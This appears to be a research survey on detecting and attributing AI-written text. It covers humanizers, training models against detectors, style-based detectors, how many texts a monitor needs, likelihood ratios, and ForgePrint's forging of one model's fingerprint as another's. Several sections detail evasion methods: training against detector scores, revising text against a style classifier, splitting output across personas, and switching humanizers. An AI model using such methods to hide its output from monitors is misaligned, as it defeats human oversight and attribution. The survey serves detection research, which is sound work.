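People who often use language models to write can be very good at spotting disguised text. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) paid five such people to judge which of 300 non-fiction articles were written by AI. Half were, and the majority vote was wrong on only one article. Four people who rarely used language models, or never used them for writing, did no better than guessing on the first 60 articles, though they were almost as confident as the five frequent users.

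In one batch of 60 articles, a paraphraser had rewritten GPT-4o's texts. In another, OpenAI's o1-pro had humanized its own articles. The majority vote identified all 30 AI texts in each batch and flagged no human articles. On the humanized batch, Pangram caught 27 of the 30 AI texts, GPTZero 14, Fast-DetectGPT 7 and Binoculars 2. A version of Pangram for humanized text caught 29 but wrongly flagged 3 of the 30 human articles.

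The readers noticed words that models overuse, such as "crucial" and "testament", but also formulaic structure, vaguely optimistic endings and a lack of originality. Rewriting sentence by sentence can replace the words but leaves the structure and ideas unchanged. This fits with what Bao and colleagues found about content.

No single reader was as reliable as the group. One of the five missed all 30 humanized articles because they relied too much on informal language as a sign of a human author, and another mistook 7 of the 30 human-written ones for AI text. At two dollars per reader, using all five cost ten dollars per article, which is affordable for an investigator with a handful of suspicious documents but too expensive for a platform with a million posts. The AI articles also came from 2024 models, and Russell and colleagues didn't test the commercial humanizers that give detectors the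 most trouble.

### Naming the model after a rewrite

These humanizer tests all measure whether a monitor can still tell that a text came from an AI. In *Two Birds with One Stone*, Rao, Mohamed and colleagues (2025) tested whether a monitor can still identify which AI wrote it. They trained a classifier on news articles by eight models from 2022 and 2023, including GPT-4 and LLaMA-65B. They then disguised 500 English texts in two ways: by swapping synonyms with the program Mutant-X, and by translating the texts into French and back.

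Mutant-X was much less effective at hiding language models than at hiding bloggers from an unprepared classifier. Accuracy fell by 0.6 to 9.0 percentage points, depending on the model. The largest drop was for GPT-4, from 91.7% to about 83%. Rao and colleagues suggest that replacing words with synonyms disrupted GPT-4's text more because its vocabulary is distinctive. There were only about 60 texts per model, so the smaller differences could easily be due to chance.

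Translation hid the source better, lowering accuracy by 4.4 to 17.0 points. Accuracy fell most on models the classifier already had trouble identifying. It fell from 57.4% to about 40% on LLaMA-65B, but only from 91.8% to about 87% on Vicuna-13B. Guessing would get roughly 12%.

The classifier was the weaker kind of monitor, with no training on disguised text, but it still identified most of the models fairly well. However, neither disguise was very demanding. Mutant-X uses an internal classifier to guide its changes, and Rao and colleagues ran it with its default settings, so it may not have altered the habits that distinguish one model from another. Newer humanizers rewrite text far more thoroughly. Sun and colleagues' retrained classifiers worked well on ordinary paraphrases, but it is an open question how well any classifier, retrained or not, could identify the model behind text rewritten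 by a commercial humanizer.

A hider could also translate the text and leave it in the new language. When Rao and colleagues trained a classifier in one language and tested it in another, its accuracy at naming the model ranged from about 21%, close to guessing, to 91%. The classifier transferred well between related languages such as Russian and Ukrainian, and training on English or Spanish usually carried over to several other languages. Nobody had disguised these texts, so the change of language alone caused the failures. To prepare for translated text, a monitor would need samples of each candidate model's writing in the target language, preferably translated with the software the hider used.

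## Can a model be trained to escape detection?

An operator who can train the model can change how it writes so that all its text is harder to detect, rather than running each text through a humanizer. This works against many detectors, but much less well against those that compare writing styles.

### Using the detector as a teacher

Nicks, Mitchell and colleagues (2024), in *Language Model Detectors Are Easily Optimized Against*, argue that anyone who can submit texts to a detector can train a model to beat it. The model writes two versions of a text, the detector scores both, and the training makes the model slightly more likely to write like the version that looked more human. If the detector's score were all that counted, the model could win by writing nonsense, so the training also penalises it for drifting too far from the original model:

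training goal = humanness score − β × distance from the original model

The number β sets how strong the penalty is. With a very weak penalty, a model trained against GPTZero wrote that neuroimaging evidence suggests two "lost" British Army battalions at Singapore "fell foul of Zener Cards".

With stricter penalties, the text stayed mostly readable. Nicks and colleagues trained copies of a small Llama 2 model, each against a different detector. For six of those detectors, the table shows the AUROC on the original model's text and on text from the copy trained against that detector.

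| Detector | Original model | Trained copy |
|---|---|---|
| Originality.ai | 0.99 | 0.62 |
| OpenAI's classifier for GPT-2 text | 0.84 | 0.63 |
| DetectGPT | 0.81 | 0.47 |
| Sapling | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Average log-probability | 0.69 | 0.32 |
| Winston AI | 0.53 | 0.20 |

Sapling was the only detector that still worked after the training. Winston AI was close to guessing even before the training, so its failure is weaker evidence of the training's effect than it seems. The paper gives conflicting figures for GPTZero, 0.57 in one place and 0.16 in another. The whole process cost a few hundred dollars.

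Models trained against one detector sometimes fooled others too. The copy trained against OpenAI's classifier lowered Originality.ai's AUROC from 0.99 to 0.69, probably because the two detectors use similar networks, but it didn't lower Sapling's or GPTZero's. The copy that thoroughly beat Winston AI did little against the rest. The median AUROC across five detectors was 0.78 on its text, compared with 0.75 on the original model's. A model can apparently beat a detector by exploiting a weakness that few other detectors share.

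In a test closer to real use, a small chat model learned to write short stories that Originality.ai would miss. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the detector caught 89% of the stories before training, 32% after one round and 23% after a second.

The training made the writing somewhat worse. Human judges compared passages by the original Llama model and the copy trained against Originality.ai, and preferred the original 61% of the time.

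Nicks and colleagues also report that longer passages hardly helped the detector. Doubling the length raised the AUROC of OpenAI's classifier from 0.84 to 0.92 on the original model's text, but only from 0.63 to 0.67 on the trained copy's. Length still helped on the copy's text, but the detector had so little signal there that doubling the length raised the score only slightly. If the two halves of a passage give independent evidence and the scores follow a bell curve, doubling the length should raise 0.84 to 0.92 and 0.63 to 0.68, which is almost exactly what happened.

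Nicks and colleagues conclude that robust detection "may be unsolvable in practical settings", because a model can be trained to evade any new detector. They suggest some countermeasures but didn't test them. A company could offer its detector only to approved users, or give a verdict of "AI" or "human" with no score. Without scores, the model can't learn from comparing two drafts that get the same verdict, but honest users also can't tell how confident the detector is.

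The experiments don't support so broad a conclusion, because every detector in them was unprepared. A retrained detector might have caught the copies' text.

### A detector that resisted

Rivera Soto, Chen and Andrews (2026), in *Attacks on Machine-Text Detectors Retain Stylistic Fingerprints*, repeated this kind of training but tested a different kind of detector. Their StyleDetect compares a text's style embedding with the average for 100 samples of AI text, which in this experiment came from each model before this training. For comparison, they also tested SemDetect, which used the same samples but an embedding of meaning instead of style.

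The researchers trained three small open-weight models, two from Mistral and one from the Qwen family, to write Reddit comments that would fool Fast-DetectGPT. They also trained versions to fool StyleDetect. In a separate test, they disguised comments that other models had already written. The table gives each detector's AUROC.

| Disguise | Fast-DetectGPT | Binoculars | SemDetect | StyleDetect |
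|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Training the model** | | | | |
| None | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.97 |
| Trained against Fast-DetectGPT | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.66 | 0.96 |
| Trained against StyleDetect | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.96 |
| **Disguising finished text** | | | | |
| None | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.98 |
| OUTFOX (shows a model a detector's past verdicts) | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| Paraphrased by DIPPER | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.72 | 0.89 |
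| Paraphrased by GPT-4o mini | 0.59 | 0.68 | 0.75 | 0.99 |
| GPT-4o mini, told to imitate an author | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.98 |
| TinyStyler (rewrites in an author's style) | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.69 | 0.87 |

Training a model to evade Fast-DetectGPT also defeated Binoculars, which relies on much the same signal, but it barely affected StyleDetect. Training against StyleDetect itself barely affected it either. TinyStyler weakened StyleDetect the most, but it made the text much easier for Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars to catch.

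SemDetect's scores also barely changed with training, though they were already poor before it. So StyleDetect isn't the only kind of detector that can withstand this training, and to do so a detector may only need to rely on something other than predictability. StyleDetect was much more accurate than SemDetect given the same samples, which suggests that the samples alone don't explain its success.

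### Reading the score backwards

Fast-DetectGPT's AUROC of 0.35 is below chance, since it ranked the model's text as more human in 65% of pairs. A monitor who knew about the training could reverse the score and flag the most human-looking texts. That would turn 0.35 into 0.65, which is what Fast-DetectGPT scored before the training. Reversing Winston AI's score in the earlier study would turn 0.20 into 0.80, far better than the 0.53 it scored on the untrained model.

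The training made the models' text less predictable than human writing. This difference can also be detected, but whoever runs the monitor has to know when to reverse the score. Reversing it for every text would clear ordinary AI text and flag people who write unusually. An operator could also stop the training earlier, when the AUROC is close to 0.5. The copy trained against DetectGPT ended at 0.47, where reversing the score gains almost nothing.

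### Why the style survived

In one example from Rivera Soto and colleagues, a Mistral model began a comment about a fantasy series with "I know, right? The suspense was killing me!" After training against Fast-DetectGPT, it wrote about "appreciating the dogs' presence instead" and ended with "A testament to George R.R. Martin's captivating narrative." The comment's perplexity rose from 19 to 67, so a detector that measures predictability would score it as more human. But few people write comments like that, and "testament" is one of the words that experienced readers in Russell and colleagues' study used to identify AI text.

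Rivera Soto and colleagues argue that there is no general human style for a model to learn. Each person has their own, and a text can become less machine-like in many ways without resembling any person's style. The style embedding learned to tell people apart using fairly small amounts of their writing, so it picks up details that a predictability score doesn't measure.

This explains why training against Fast-DetectGPT left the style intact, but not why training against StyleDetect also failed, since that reward did measure style. One possible reason is that the model is only trained on choices between two of its own drafts. If both drafts have the same habits, choosing the better one does little to help the model lose them.

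Models may learn to escape detection better when they are trained to imitate human writing. *Stress-testing Machine Generated Text Detection* (2025) reports that training models towards the style of human-written text made their output harder for several trained classifiers to detect.

### Imitating particular people

Rivera Soto and colleagues tested their own explanation by building a system that rewrites an AI text to match one real person's style, using samples of that person's writing. They first trained it to recover people's original wording from machine paraphrases, then trained it further against a detector built specifically to recognise its output. Its version of the fantasy comment begins "Lol yea it was killing me I was so pumped" and has a perplexity of 139.

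When each text was judged on its own, this system evaded all nine detectors in the test, including three that compare writing styles. It mostly preserved the meaning, according to an automatic similarity score, but it sometimes changed what the writer said. For example, it replaced a blogger's "been thinking a lot about my goals" with "talking to myself lately".

The disguise weakened when the detectors could use several texts from the same source. For each group of texts, the researchers averaged each detector's scores and reported whichever detector did best. They used a version of AUROC that only counts thresholds with a false-positive rate of up to 1%, scaled so that guessing still gives 0.5. These are the results for blog posts by newer Qwen and Mistral models:

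| Blog posts | 1 text | 5 texts | 10 texts | 25 texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not rewritten | 0.907 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Rewritten | 0.590 | 0.868 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

On the usual scaling, 0.907 means the best detector caught about four-fifths of single posts at these strict thresholds, and 0.590 means it caught a little under a fifth. With ten rewritten posts, detection was almost perfect.

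Detectors needed more texts to identify the source of Reddit comments and Amazon reviews. With ten texts, the best detector scored 0.676 on rewritten comments and 0.621 on rewritten reviews, compared with 1.000 on the unaltered versions of both. In the main test, which used older models, the system's Reddit comments stayed hard to detect in groups of up to 50. Five comments were enough to detect a model trained only against Fast-DetectGPT.

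Rivera Soto and colleagues think blogs were the hardest to disguise because the system had trained only on Reddit comments, which are less formal. The system also hid text better when it rewrote passages closer in length to those comments. The best detector scored 1.000 on three paragraphs when the system rewrote whole student essays at once, but only 0.739 on five when it rewrote each paragraph separately.

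Detection should improve with more texts, since Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) proved that small differences become detectable as samples accumulate. But the experiment probably makes detection look easier than it would be on a real platform. The monitor wouldn't know in advance which of the nine detectors to trust, and an account might mix disguised AI posts with posts by a person.

The human texts are a more serious problem. The test set contains one text per person, so a group of ten human posts averages out ten people's habits. A real account usually belongs to one person, and someone who always writes a bit like a machine will still look like one after ten posts. The false-positive rate for real accounts could therefore be higher than in this test.

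### Practising on a style detector without training

A capable model may be able to lower a style detector's score without any training. Maier, Zaiss and Bayer (2026), in *Beating the Style Detector*, had Claude Opus 4.7 write letters and speeches in the styles of 81 people, with one sample from each. A classifier using a style embedding separated these imitations from human writing with an AUROC of 0.952. (It scored 0.931 on GPT-5.5's imitations, but mostly because of their length.)

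The researchers then let an Opus agent revise five of its imitations, showing it the classifier's score after each of up to 20 attempts. The classifier ended up labeling two of the five as human, and the other three scored much closer to the threshold than before.

Five texts are too few for a reliable success rate, and an AI agent did most of the research in about three hours. Still, the result is a reason to be cautious about drawing conclusions from the failure to train models to evade StyleDetect. The agent was trying to sound like a particular person and could revise each text many times, whereas the training only rewarded the better of two ordinary drafts. However, the agent needed the detector's score for every text, and a monitor can prevent access to those scores by keeping the detector private.

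### Where the examples come from

Unlike Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars, StyleDetect needs samples of AI text. In the main experiment, those samples came from the same model that the researchers then trained. This favored StyleDetect, since a monitor facing an unknown model wouldn't have such samples.

StyleDetect may not need samples from the model whose text it is checking. Rivera Soto and colleagues gave it samples from one model and tested it on undisguised text by another. On the stricter version of AUROC, it scored between 0.75 and 0.91, compared with 0.81 to 0.92 when the samples and the text came from the same model. This is better news for detection than for model attribution, because it means that much of what StyleDetect recognises is common to many AI models. A model trained to evade detection may have lost the habits that distinguish it from other models, even if its text still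 looks machine-written.

A later paper by the same three researchers, *Unsupervised Style Representation Learning for AI-Text Detection via Paraphrase Inversion* (Rivera Soto, Chen and Andrews, 2026), presents a detector that relies on people's styles varying more than models' do. Because of this difference, AI texts cluster together in a style embedding while human texts spread out. The detector learns the centre of the AI cluster and classifies anything far from it as human. It still has to train on text by many models, but it doesn't need any from the suspected model.

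When samples from the suspected model are available, even a few can substantially improve detection with the new embedding. On undisguised text, the detector scored 0.69 on the stricter measure with one sample and 0.96 with five, while Binoculars scored 0.69. It detected DIPPER's paraphrases much better when the monitor added paraphrased samples to the ordinary ones.

This matches what Zhai and colleagues found for disguised bloggers. StyleDetect failed on single texts from the system that imitates particular people, but its samples in that test included none of the system's own output. A monitor who had collected some of the rewritten texts might do considerably better.

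### Small models and short texts

These researchers trained only models with 13 billion parameters or fewer to evade detectors, far smaller than the largest open-weight models. Larger models may be somewhat better at evasion. When Nicks and colleagues trained a 13-billion-parameter Llama model in the same way as the 7-billion one, it lowered the detector's AUROC to 0.26, compared with 0.28 for the smaller model. GPT-4 also judged the larger model's text more fluent in 73% of comparisons.

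Operators can't train a closed model such as Claude unless its provider lets them, but they may not have to. The system that imitates people runs on a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, and it disguised text by both GPT-4o mini and open models. A frontier model could handle the difficult task of deceiving someone, and a small trained model could then change how its messages sound.

The texts in the Reddit tests were also short, at most 128 tokens, or about 95 words. Short texts make hiding easier, and Fast-DetectGPT scored only 0.65 even before the model was trained to evade detection. The results are therefore weaker evidence about long reports, which give a monitor more text to examine. The essay test also suggests that hiding is harder to sustain in longer texts.

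## How much text does a monitor need, and how strong is a match as evidence?

Detectors that failed on a single disguised blog post succeeded on ten, so the amount of text a monitor has may matter as much as the detector. In early 2023, one group of researchers at the University of Maryland argued that reliable detection becomes impossible as models learn to write like people. Another group there replied that a monitor can compensate by collecting more text. The two positions are compatible because the impossibility result applies to a single text.

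### The limit on one text

Both groups measured the difference between two sources of text by their *total variation distance* (TV). Take any set of texts, such as all texts with a heading. Each source has some probability of producing a text in that set, and TV is the largest gap between the two probabilities that any set gives:

TV = largest value of |P(set) − Q(set)|

Suppose texts differ only in tone. A model writes formal texts 50% of the time, neutral ones 30% and casual ones 20%, while people write them 40%, 30% and 30% of the time. The largest gap is 10 percentage points, so the total variation distance (TV) is 0.1. TV ranges from 0 for identical sources to 1 for sources that never produce the same text.

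A detector picks out a set of texts to flag. The share of model texts it catches and the share of human texts it wrongly flags are the two probabilities for that set, so they can't differ by more than TV:

share caught ≤ false-positive rate + TV

With a TV of 0.1 and a false-positive rate of 1%, no detector can catch more than 11% of the model's texts. Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, turned this into a limit on AUROC. AUROC is the area under a curve that plots the share caught against the false-positive rate, and that curve can't rise above the false-positive rate plus TV, or above 1. The area under this ceiling gives the limit:

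AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

With a TV of 0.1, a detector's AUROC can be at most 0.5 + 0.1 − 0.005 = 0.595, barely better than guessing. With a TV of 0.5, the maximum is 0.875. To catch 90% of AI texts at a false-positive rate of 1%, a detector needs a TV of at least 0.89. The limit holds for any two sources, so it also applies to telling Claude from Kimi K3, or a model from the person it imitates.

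Sadasivan and colleagues expected total variation distance (TV) to shrink as models improve, and found that it did across four sizes of GPT-2. To make the calculation manageable, they sorted the vocabulary into five groups and compared sequences of group labels. This discards most of what distinguishes one writer from another, which can make two sources look more alike but never less.

Modern detectors give a better estimate, because the same inequality sets a minimum for TV, which is the share caught minus the false-positive rate. In the tests by Desai and colleagues, Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97% of fully AI-written texts and wrongly flagged 0.01% of human ones. TV on those datasets was therefore at least about 0.97, and the expected convergence hasn't happened for ordinary text. A disguise can still bring the sources closer, but a detector's failure wouldn't show how much closer.

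### Adding more texts

A month after Sadasivan and colleagues, Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, applied the same limit to a batch of texts. If two sources differ at all, the TV between batches rises towards 1 as the batches grow, and the limit on AUROC rises with it. For n independent texts, their proof arrives at this condition:

n ≥ (1/TV²) × ln(2 / (1 − target AUROC))

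For a target of 0.95, the logarithm is 3.69, which gives 369 texts at a TV of 0.1 and 15 at a TV of 0.5.

The proof shows that this many texts is enough for a monitor, but not that a monitor needs this many. It uses a detector that counts how many of the n texts fall into the set with the largest gap between the sources. This count separates the sources once n is large, but a better detector might need fewer texts. Chakraborty and colleagues nevertheless write that "we require" this many. *Language Models Optimized to Fool Detectors Still Have a Distinct Style* (Rivera Soto, Chen and Andrews, 2025) also treats the formula as a minimum, and uses it to build a measure of how much human and AI text overlap.

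The proof also has a gap. It assumes that the best detector reaches the AUROC ceiling, which would require reaching it at every threshold, but the lemma behind the proof guarantees this at only one threshold. Without the assumption, the same argument requires 600 texts to guarantee an AUROC of 0.95 at a TV of 0.1.

The true minimum is much lower. If two sources have a TV of 0.1, the probability that n texts contain no clue to their source is at least 0.9ⁿ, so an AUROC of 0.95 requires at least 11 texts.

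| TV | Best possible AUROC on one text | Texts needed for 0.95, at the very least | Enough, according to Chakraborty and colleagues | Enough, without their assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.595 | 11 | 369 | 600 |
| 0.5 | 0.875 | 2 | 15 | 24 |

The number of texts a monitor needs depends on how the sources differ, which TV doesn't capture. Suppose a model uses some phrase in 10% of its texts and people never use it. TV is 0.1, a single appearance is enough to identify the model, and 22 texts are enough for an AUROC of 0.95. If the phrase instead appears in 55% of the model's texts and 45% of people's, TV is still 0.1, but each text gives only weak evidence, and the monitor needs about 130 texts to reach the same AUROC.

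Pensia, Jog and Loh (2024) show in *The Sample Complexity of Simple Binary Hypothesis Testing* that, as a general rule, when the two sources are equally likely, the number of texts needed grows as 1 divided by their Hellinger divergence. This measure gives extra weight to things one source does and the other never does. A disguise that removes a model's rare giveaways, and leaves only small differences in how often it uses common words, pushes the monitor towards the bad case, where the number grows as 1/TV² (TV is the total variation distance between the sources).

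Chakraborty and colleagues also tested pooling, and a simple classifier's AUROC rose from 0.73 with one text to 0.97 with two. If scores follow a bell curve, a second independent text should raise the AUROC only to about 0.81, so something else in the experiment probably helped.

### What pooling assumes

The formula assumes independent texts, but posts from one account rarely are. An agent that pastes the same message to 100 people has given the monitor only one text. Sharing a subject also makes posts less independent. If the detector's scores for an account's posts have a correlation of 0.1 with each other, say because the posts are all about tax law, then averaging 100 posts gives about as much information as averaging nine independent ones, and no number of posts would give more than ten independent ones would. Chakraborty and colleagues' second theorem covers related texts and requires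 more of them, but it assumes that the texts fall into separate groups that are independent of each other.

A monitor must also know that the texts share a source. Chakraborty and colleagues use the example of a Twitter account, which suits a bot that always posts from one account. An agent that writes two messages under each of 500 personas produces 1,000 messages, but the monitor sees 500 accounts with two messages each. To pool them, the monitor would already have to know that they came from the same agent, which may be what it is trying to find out.

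Detection is harder when a monitor has to guess which accounts to pool. If only a tenth of the pooled texts come from the model, the total variation distance (TV) between the pool and human writing is a tenth of what it would be if they all did, and the number of texts that guarantees a result rises a hundredfold.

Pooling texts also requires the disguise to stay the same. An operator who changes humanizers every week gives the monitor a new source to learn each time. If the operator picks at random from a few humanizers, the mixture is a stable source and pooling works in principle. But the proof assumes that the detector has the exact probability of each source producing any given text, while a real monitor has to estimate those probabilities from the samples available.

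The same problem arises with the human texts, because people don't share one style. Garland (2026), in *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations*, works out what this means for a university, where the marker has one essay and doesn't know how the student normally writes. Suppose a share π of students write within a TV of δ from AI text, and a detector catches a share β of AI texts. Then, averaged over all students:

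false-positive rate ≥ π × (β − δ)

In Garland's example, the writing of 10% of students is within 0.05 of AI text, and the detector catches 80% of AI text. The false-positive rate is therefore at least 7.5%, or at least 750 false accusations among 10,000 honest students. The inequality behind this bound is sound, but Garland chose the values for illustration, to reproduce the high error rates in earlier studies.

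Results from newer detectors suggest much less overlap. Gemini 4 Carbon catches 97% of AI texts with so few errors that, even allowing for chance, fewer than one in 1,000 of the human documents can have come from writers that close to AI text. But those datasets may contain few of the people Garland worries about, such as students writing in a second language to a strict format. For such a student, extra essays help only slowly, because the number the monitor needs depends on the distance between that student's style and the model's, which is small.

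### How many flags are right

When a monitor scans a whole platform, the share of flags that are correct also depends on how rare the model's texts are. Suppose 1,000 of a million messages come from the model, and a detector catches 970 of them (97%). At a false-positive rate of 0.01%, it also flags about 100 of the other 999,000 messages, so 970 of its 1,070 flags (91%) are correct. At a rate of 1%, it wrongly flags 9,990 messages, and only 9% of its flags are correct. The table also shows the results if a disguise halves the catch rate.

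| False-positive rate | Share caught | Right flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 97% | 970 | 100 | 91% |
| 0.01% | 48.5% | 485 | 100 | 83% |
| 1% | 97% | 970 | 9,990 | 9% |
| 1% | 48.5% | 485 | 9,990 | 5% |

At the lower false-positive rate, halving the catch rate makes the flags only slightly less trustworthy. The harm is that the monitor now misses 515 messages, up from 30, and the operators who tried hardest to hide probably wrote most of them.

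Even a very good detector can be wrong in most of its flags when the sought model's messages are rare. If only ten of the million messages come from that model and the false-positive rate is 0.01%, about 9% of flags are right. The share is the same when 1,000 of the messages come from the model and the false-positive rate is 1%.

The 0.01% figure also applies only to human texts, but a monitor looking for one lab's model has to rule out other models too. Claude Fable 5.2, for example, wrongly attributed about 13% of texts from other labs' models to Anthropic. If 100,000 of the million messages came from other labs' models, that rate would produce 13,000 wrong flags, and only about 7% of all flags would be right. The rate on a real platform may be lower than 13%, but assuming 0.01% would be much too optimistic.

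### How well anyone knows the error rate

The 0.01% comes from one error in 9,687 human texts, so chance has a large effect on the estimate. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.0003% to 0.058%, which is about 3 to 575 wrong flags in the example of a million messages.

Larger tests slowly narrow the range of plausible false positive rates. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) describes a test in which Pangram 4 flagged two of 20,100 web pages from a control period, which should contain hardly any AI text. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) reports a "zero false positive rate" for Pangram and GPTZero because neither made an error on 200 human texts, but that result is compatible with a true rate of almost 2%.

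| Errors in the test | 95% interval for the false-positive rate | Share of flags that would be right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 9,687 | 0.0003% to 0.058% | 63% to 99.7% |
| 2 of 20,100 | 0.001% to 0.036% | 73% to 99% |
| 0 of 200 | 0% to 1.8% | 5% to 100% |

These intervals account only for chance, not for a change in the kind of text, which can matter more. Gemini 4 Carbon flagged 0.5% of 812 news articles that were published after the detectors' release and that Pangram labelled human. Some of the flagged articles may be AI-written, since nobody could verify who wrote them. If they were all false alarms and the same rate applied to the million messages, 16% of flags would be correct.

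The false-positive rate also depends on what counts as a flag. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) reports that GPTZero's false-positive rate on essays submitted before ChatGPT existed rose about tenfold when the researchers counted "Mixed" verdicts and accepted lower confidence. Counting those verdicts might well be useful, because they catch more disguised text. But a tenfold rise from 0.01% would reduce the share of flags that are correct from 91% to about 49%, unless the extra correct flags made up for it.

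### The strength of a match

Forensic scientists separate the strength of a piece of evidence from how likely each explanation was beforehand. They express the strength as a *likelihood ratio*:

likelihood ratio = P(evidence | the model wrote the text) / P(evidence | something else wrote it)

The odds after the evidence are the odds before it multiplied by this ratio. In the example of a million messages, a flag at a false-positive rate of 0.01% has a ratio of 0.97 / 0.0001 = 9,700. The odds that a given message came from the model were 1 to 999 before the flag, so they are 9.7 to 1 after it, which is again a probability of 91%. It would be a serious mistake to read 9,700 as the odds that the model wrote the message.

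The ratio also shows why a detector that is useless for scanning a platform may still help in an investigation. A false-positive rate of 1% gives a ratio of 97. If other evidence has narrowed the source to two equally likely models, a match raises the odds from even to 97 to 1, a probability of about 99%. This holds only if the 1% is the rate at which the other model's texts match.

Most attribution methods produce a similarity score, not a likelihood ratio. If half of the model's own texts reach a cosine similarity of 0.9 and so do 5% of texts from other sources, a score that high has a likelihood ratio of only 10. According to *Normalisation-Based Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Forensic Authorship Verification* (2026), no current authorship verification method gives well-calibrated ratios without a separate calibration step. The calibration texts should also resemble the disputed one,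 given how much a change of subject alone disrupted the classifiers in Wang, Juola and Riddell's experiment.

Ratios from independent texts multiply, so three texts with a ratio of 10 each give a combined ratio of 1,000. Copies of the same message aren't independent, so three of them still give 10.

A failure to match is also evidence, but a disguise weakens it. If the detector catches 97% of the model's texts, a text that doesn't match has a likelihood ratio of about 0.03, which is strong evidence that the model didn't write it. If the disguise halves the catch rate, the ratio is about 0.5, and a 50% chance that the model wrote the text falls only to about one in three.

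### When someone may have forged the match

So far, another source could match the model only by accident. If someone had a reason to blame the model, they may have made the text match on purpose. Let f be the chance, supposing the model didn't write the text, that the real author was forging its style, and let s be the share of forgeries that succeed. Then:

P(match | something else wrote it) = f × s + (1 − f) × false-positive rate

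With no forgery, the ratio is 9,700. If half of forgeries succeed, it falls to about 190 when f is 1% and about 39 when f is 5%. Making the detector more accurate on ordinary text would then barely raise the ratio, because forgeries cause almost all the false matches. When f is 5%, even a detector that never matched an innocent text by accident would have a ratio of about 39.

Benchmarks can't measure f, because it depends on who would gain from the blame. It is presumably tiny for routine spam and much larger for a threatening message that someone leaks to embarrass a laboratory. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025) argues that language models make style much easier to manipulate, which should raise f in general. The paper adds that text written with a model's help seems to carry its own signatures, which may keep s down.

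There is some evidence about s, the forger's success rate, when the forger imitates a person. Claude passed as one of Gupta and Ishihara's reviewers in 2.5% of attempts. With f at 5%, that rate would bring the ratio back up to about 720. Gemini passed in 32.5% of attempts, which would leave the ratio at about 59, and a forger could choose whichever model works better.

Searching a provider's stored outputs has the same problem. Sadasivan and colleagues showed that an accuser could have the model paraphrase an innocent person's essay, which puts a near-copy in the store. The search then matched the original essay every time. If an accuser had that opportunity, a match is very weak evidence of who wrote the essay.

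Distillation can weaken a match just as much, even when no one is forging text. If a text that Claude didn't write has an even chance of coming from Kimi K3, which imitates Claude, then a match with Claude is only about twice as likely when Claude wrote the text as when it didn't.

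## Can one model's text be passed off as another's?

A false match is worse than no match because an investigator can mistake it for an answer. Suppose a fraudster writes messages with Claude and disguises them as GPT's. The investigator asks OpenAI to search its logs, and OpenAI finds nothing. Anthropic's logs might lead to the fraudster's account, but the investigator never asks Anthropic to search them.

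Distillation can accidentally cause one model's text to be mistaken for another's, as it does with Kimi K3 and Claude. The mistake can also be caused on purpose, at least with short summaries.

### Forging a fingerprint

In *Forging LLM Authorship Fingerprints with Targeted Rewriting*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2026) had four commercial models summarise the same news stories, scientific papers, chat conversations and how-to articles, so a classifier couldn't tell the models apart by subject. The models were Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4 Fast and GPT-4.1 mini.

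The researchers trained four kinds of attribution classifier on some of these summaries. The classifiers averaged 85.9% accuracy on unmodified text, compared with 25% for random guessing. They did best on papers (96.6%) and worst on chats (75.9%).

A separate set of documents went into building the forger, ForgePrint, which never queried those classifiers. ForgePrint is a small language model that learned from rewrites that a classifier of its own had assigned to the chosen model. The researchers had it disguise each model's summaries as each of the other three models' and measured success in two ways:

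- target success = P(classifier's label = chosen target)
- source evasion = P(classifier's label ≠ true source)

Both are averages over all the rewrites and all four classifiers.

| Rewriter | Source evasion | Target success | Share of evasions that reached the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIPPER (ordinary paraphrasing) | 61.3% | 20.4% | 33% |
| Strongest published method | 75.2% | 33.1% | 44% |
| ForgePrint | 85.7% | 60.8% | 71% |

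DIPPER doesn't try to imitate any particular model, so when its rewrites evade identification, they are attributed to each of the three wrong models a third of the time on average. The strongest published method, in which a language model plans a change of style and then carries it out, got its text attributed to the intended model only somewhat more often than that. Comparing the three rewriters only on how often they hide the true source makes them look much more alike than they are.

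DIPPER's result also shows how easily paraphrasing can make an unprepared classifier misidentify a text's source. About 14 of the 61 points are errors the classifiers made before any rewriting. Paraphrasing caused the rest, even though it wasn't meant to imitate another source. Sun and colleagues' retrained classifiers did much better on paraphrased text.

### Why Claude was hardest to imitate

ForgePrint's success depended much more on which model it was imitating than on which model had written the original. Its success rate was 39.7% when imitating Claude and between 64% and 70% for each of the other three models. Success also varied by kind of document, averaging 70.2% on news, 67.4% on how-to articles, 58.5% on chats and 47.2% on papers.

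The figures for Claude vary the most, from 70% on news to 5% on papers. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, Claude had summarised a physics paper using a heading, a numbered list and bullet points, and ForgePrint turned this into a single paragraph. If Claude usually formats its summaries of papers this way and ForgePrint usually writes plain paragraphs, a classifier can easily spot the fakes, which may explain the low figure for papers. ForgePrint's list of style changes came from news summaries, which probably needed less formatting.

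A forger who noticed the problem could easily add headings and bullet points, so the 5% is weak evidence that Claude's writing is hard to forge.

### A longer list of suspects

All of these classifiers chose from a closed list of four models. To see how much this mattered, the researchers kept the rewritten news summaries unchanged and trained new classifiers with one more possible answer.

| Added to the list | ForgePrint's target success on news |
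|---|---|
| Nothing | 70.2% |
| Human | 70.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 48.0% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 41.4% |

Adding "human" as a possible label made no difference. One of the classifiers labelled none of the rewrites human, so ForgePrint hid which model wrote the text but not that a machine wrote it.

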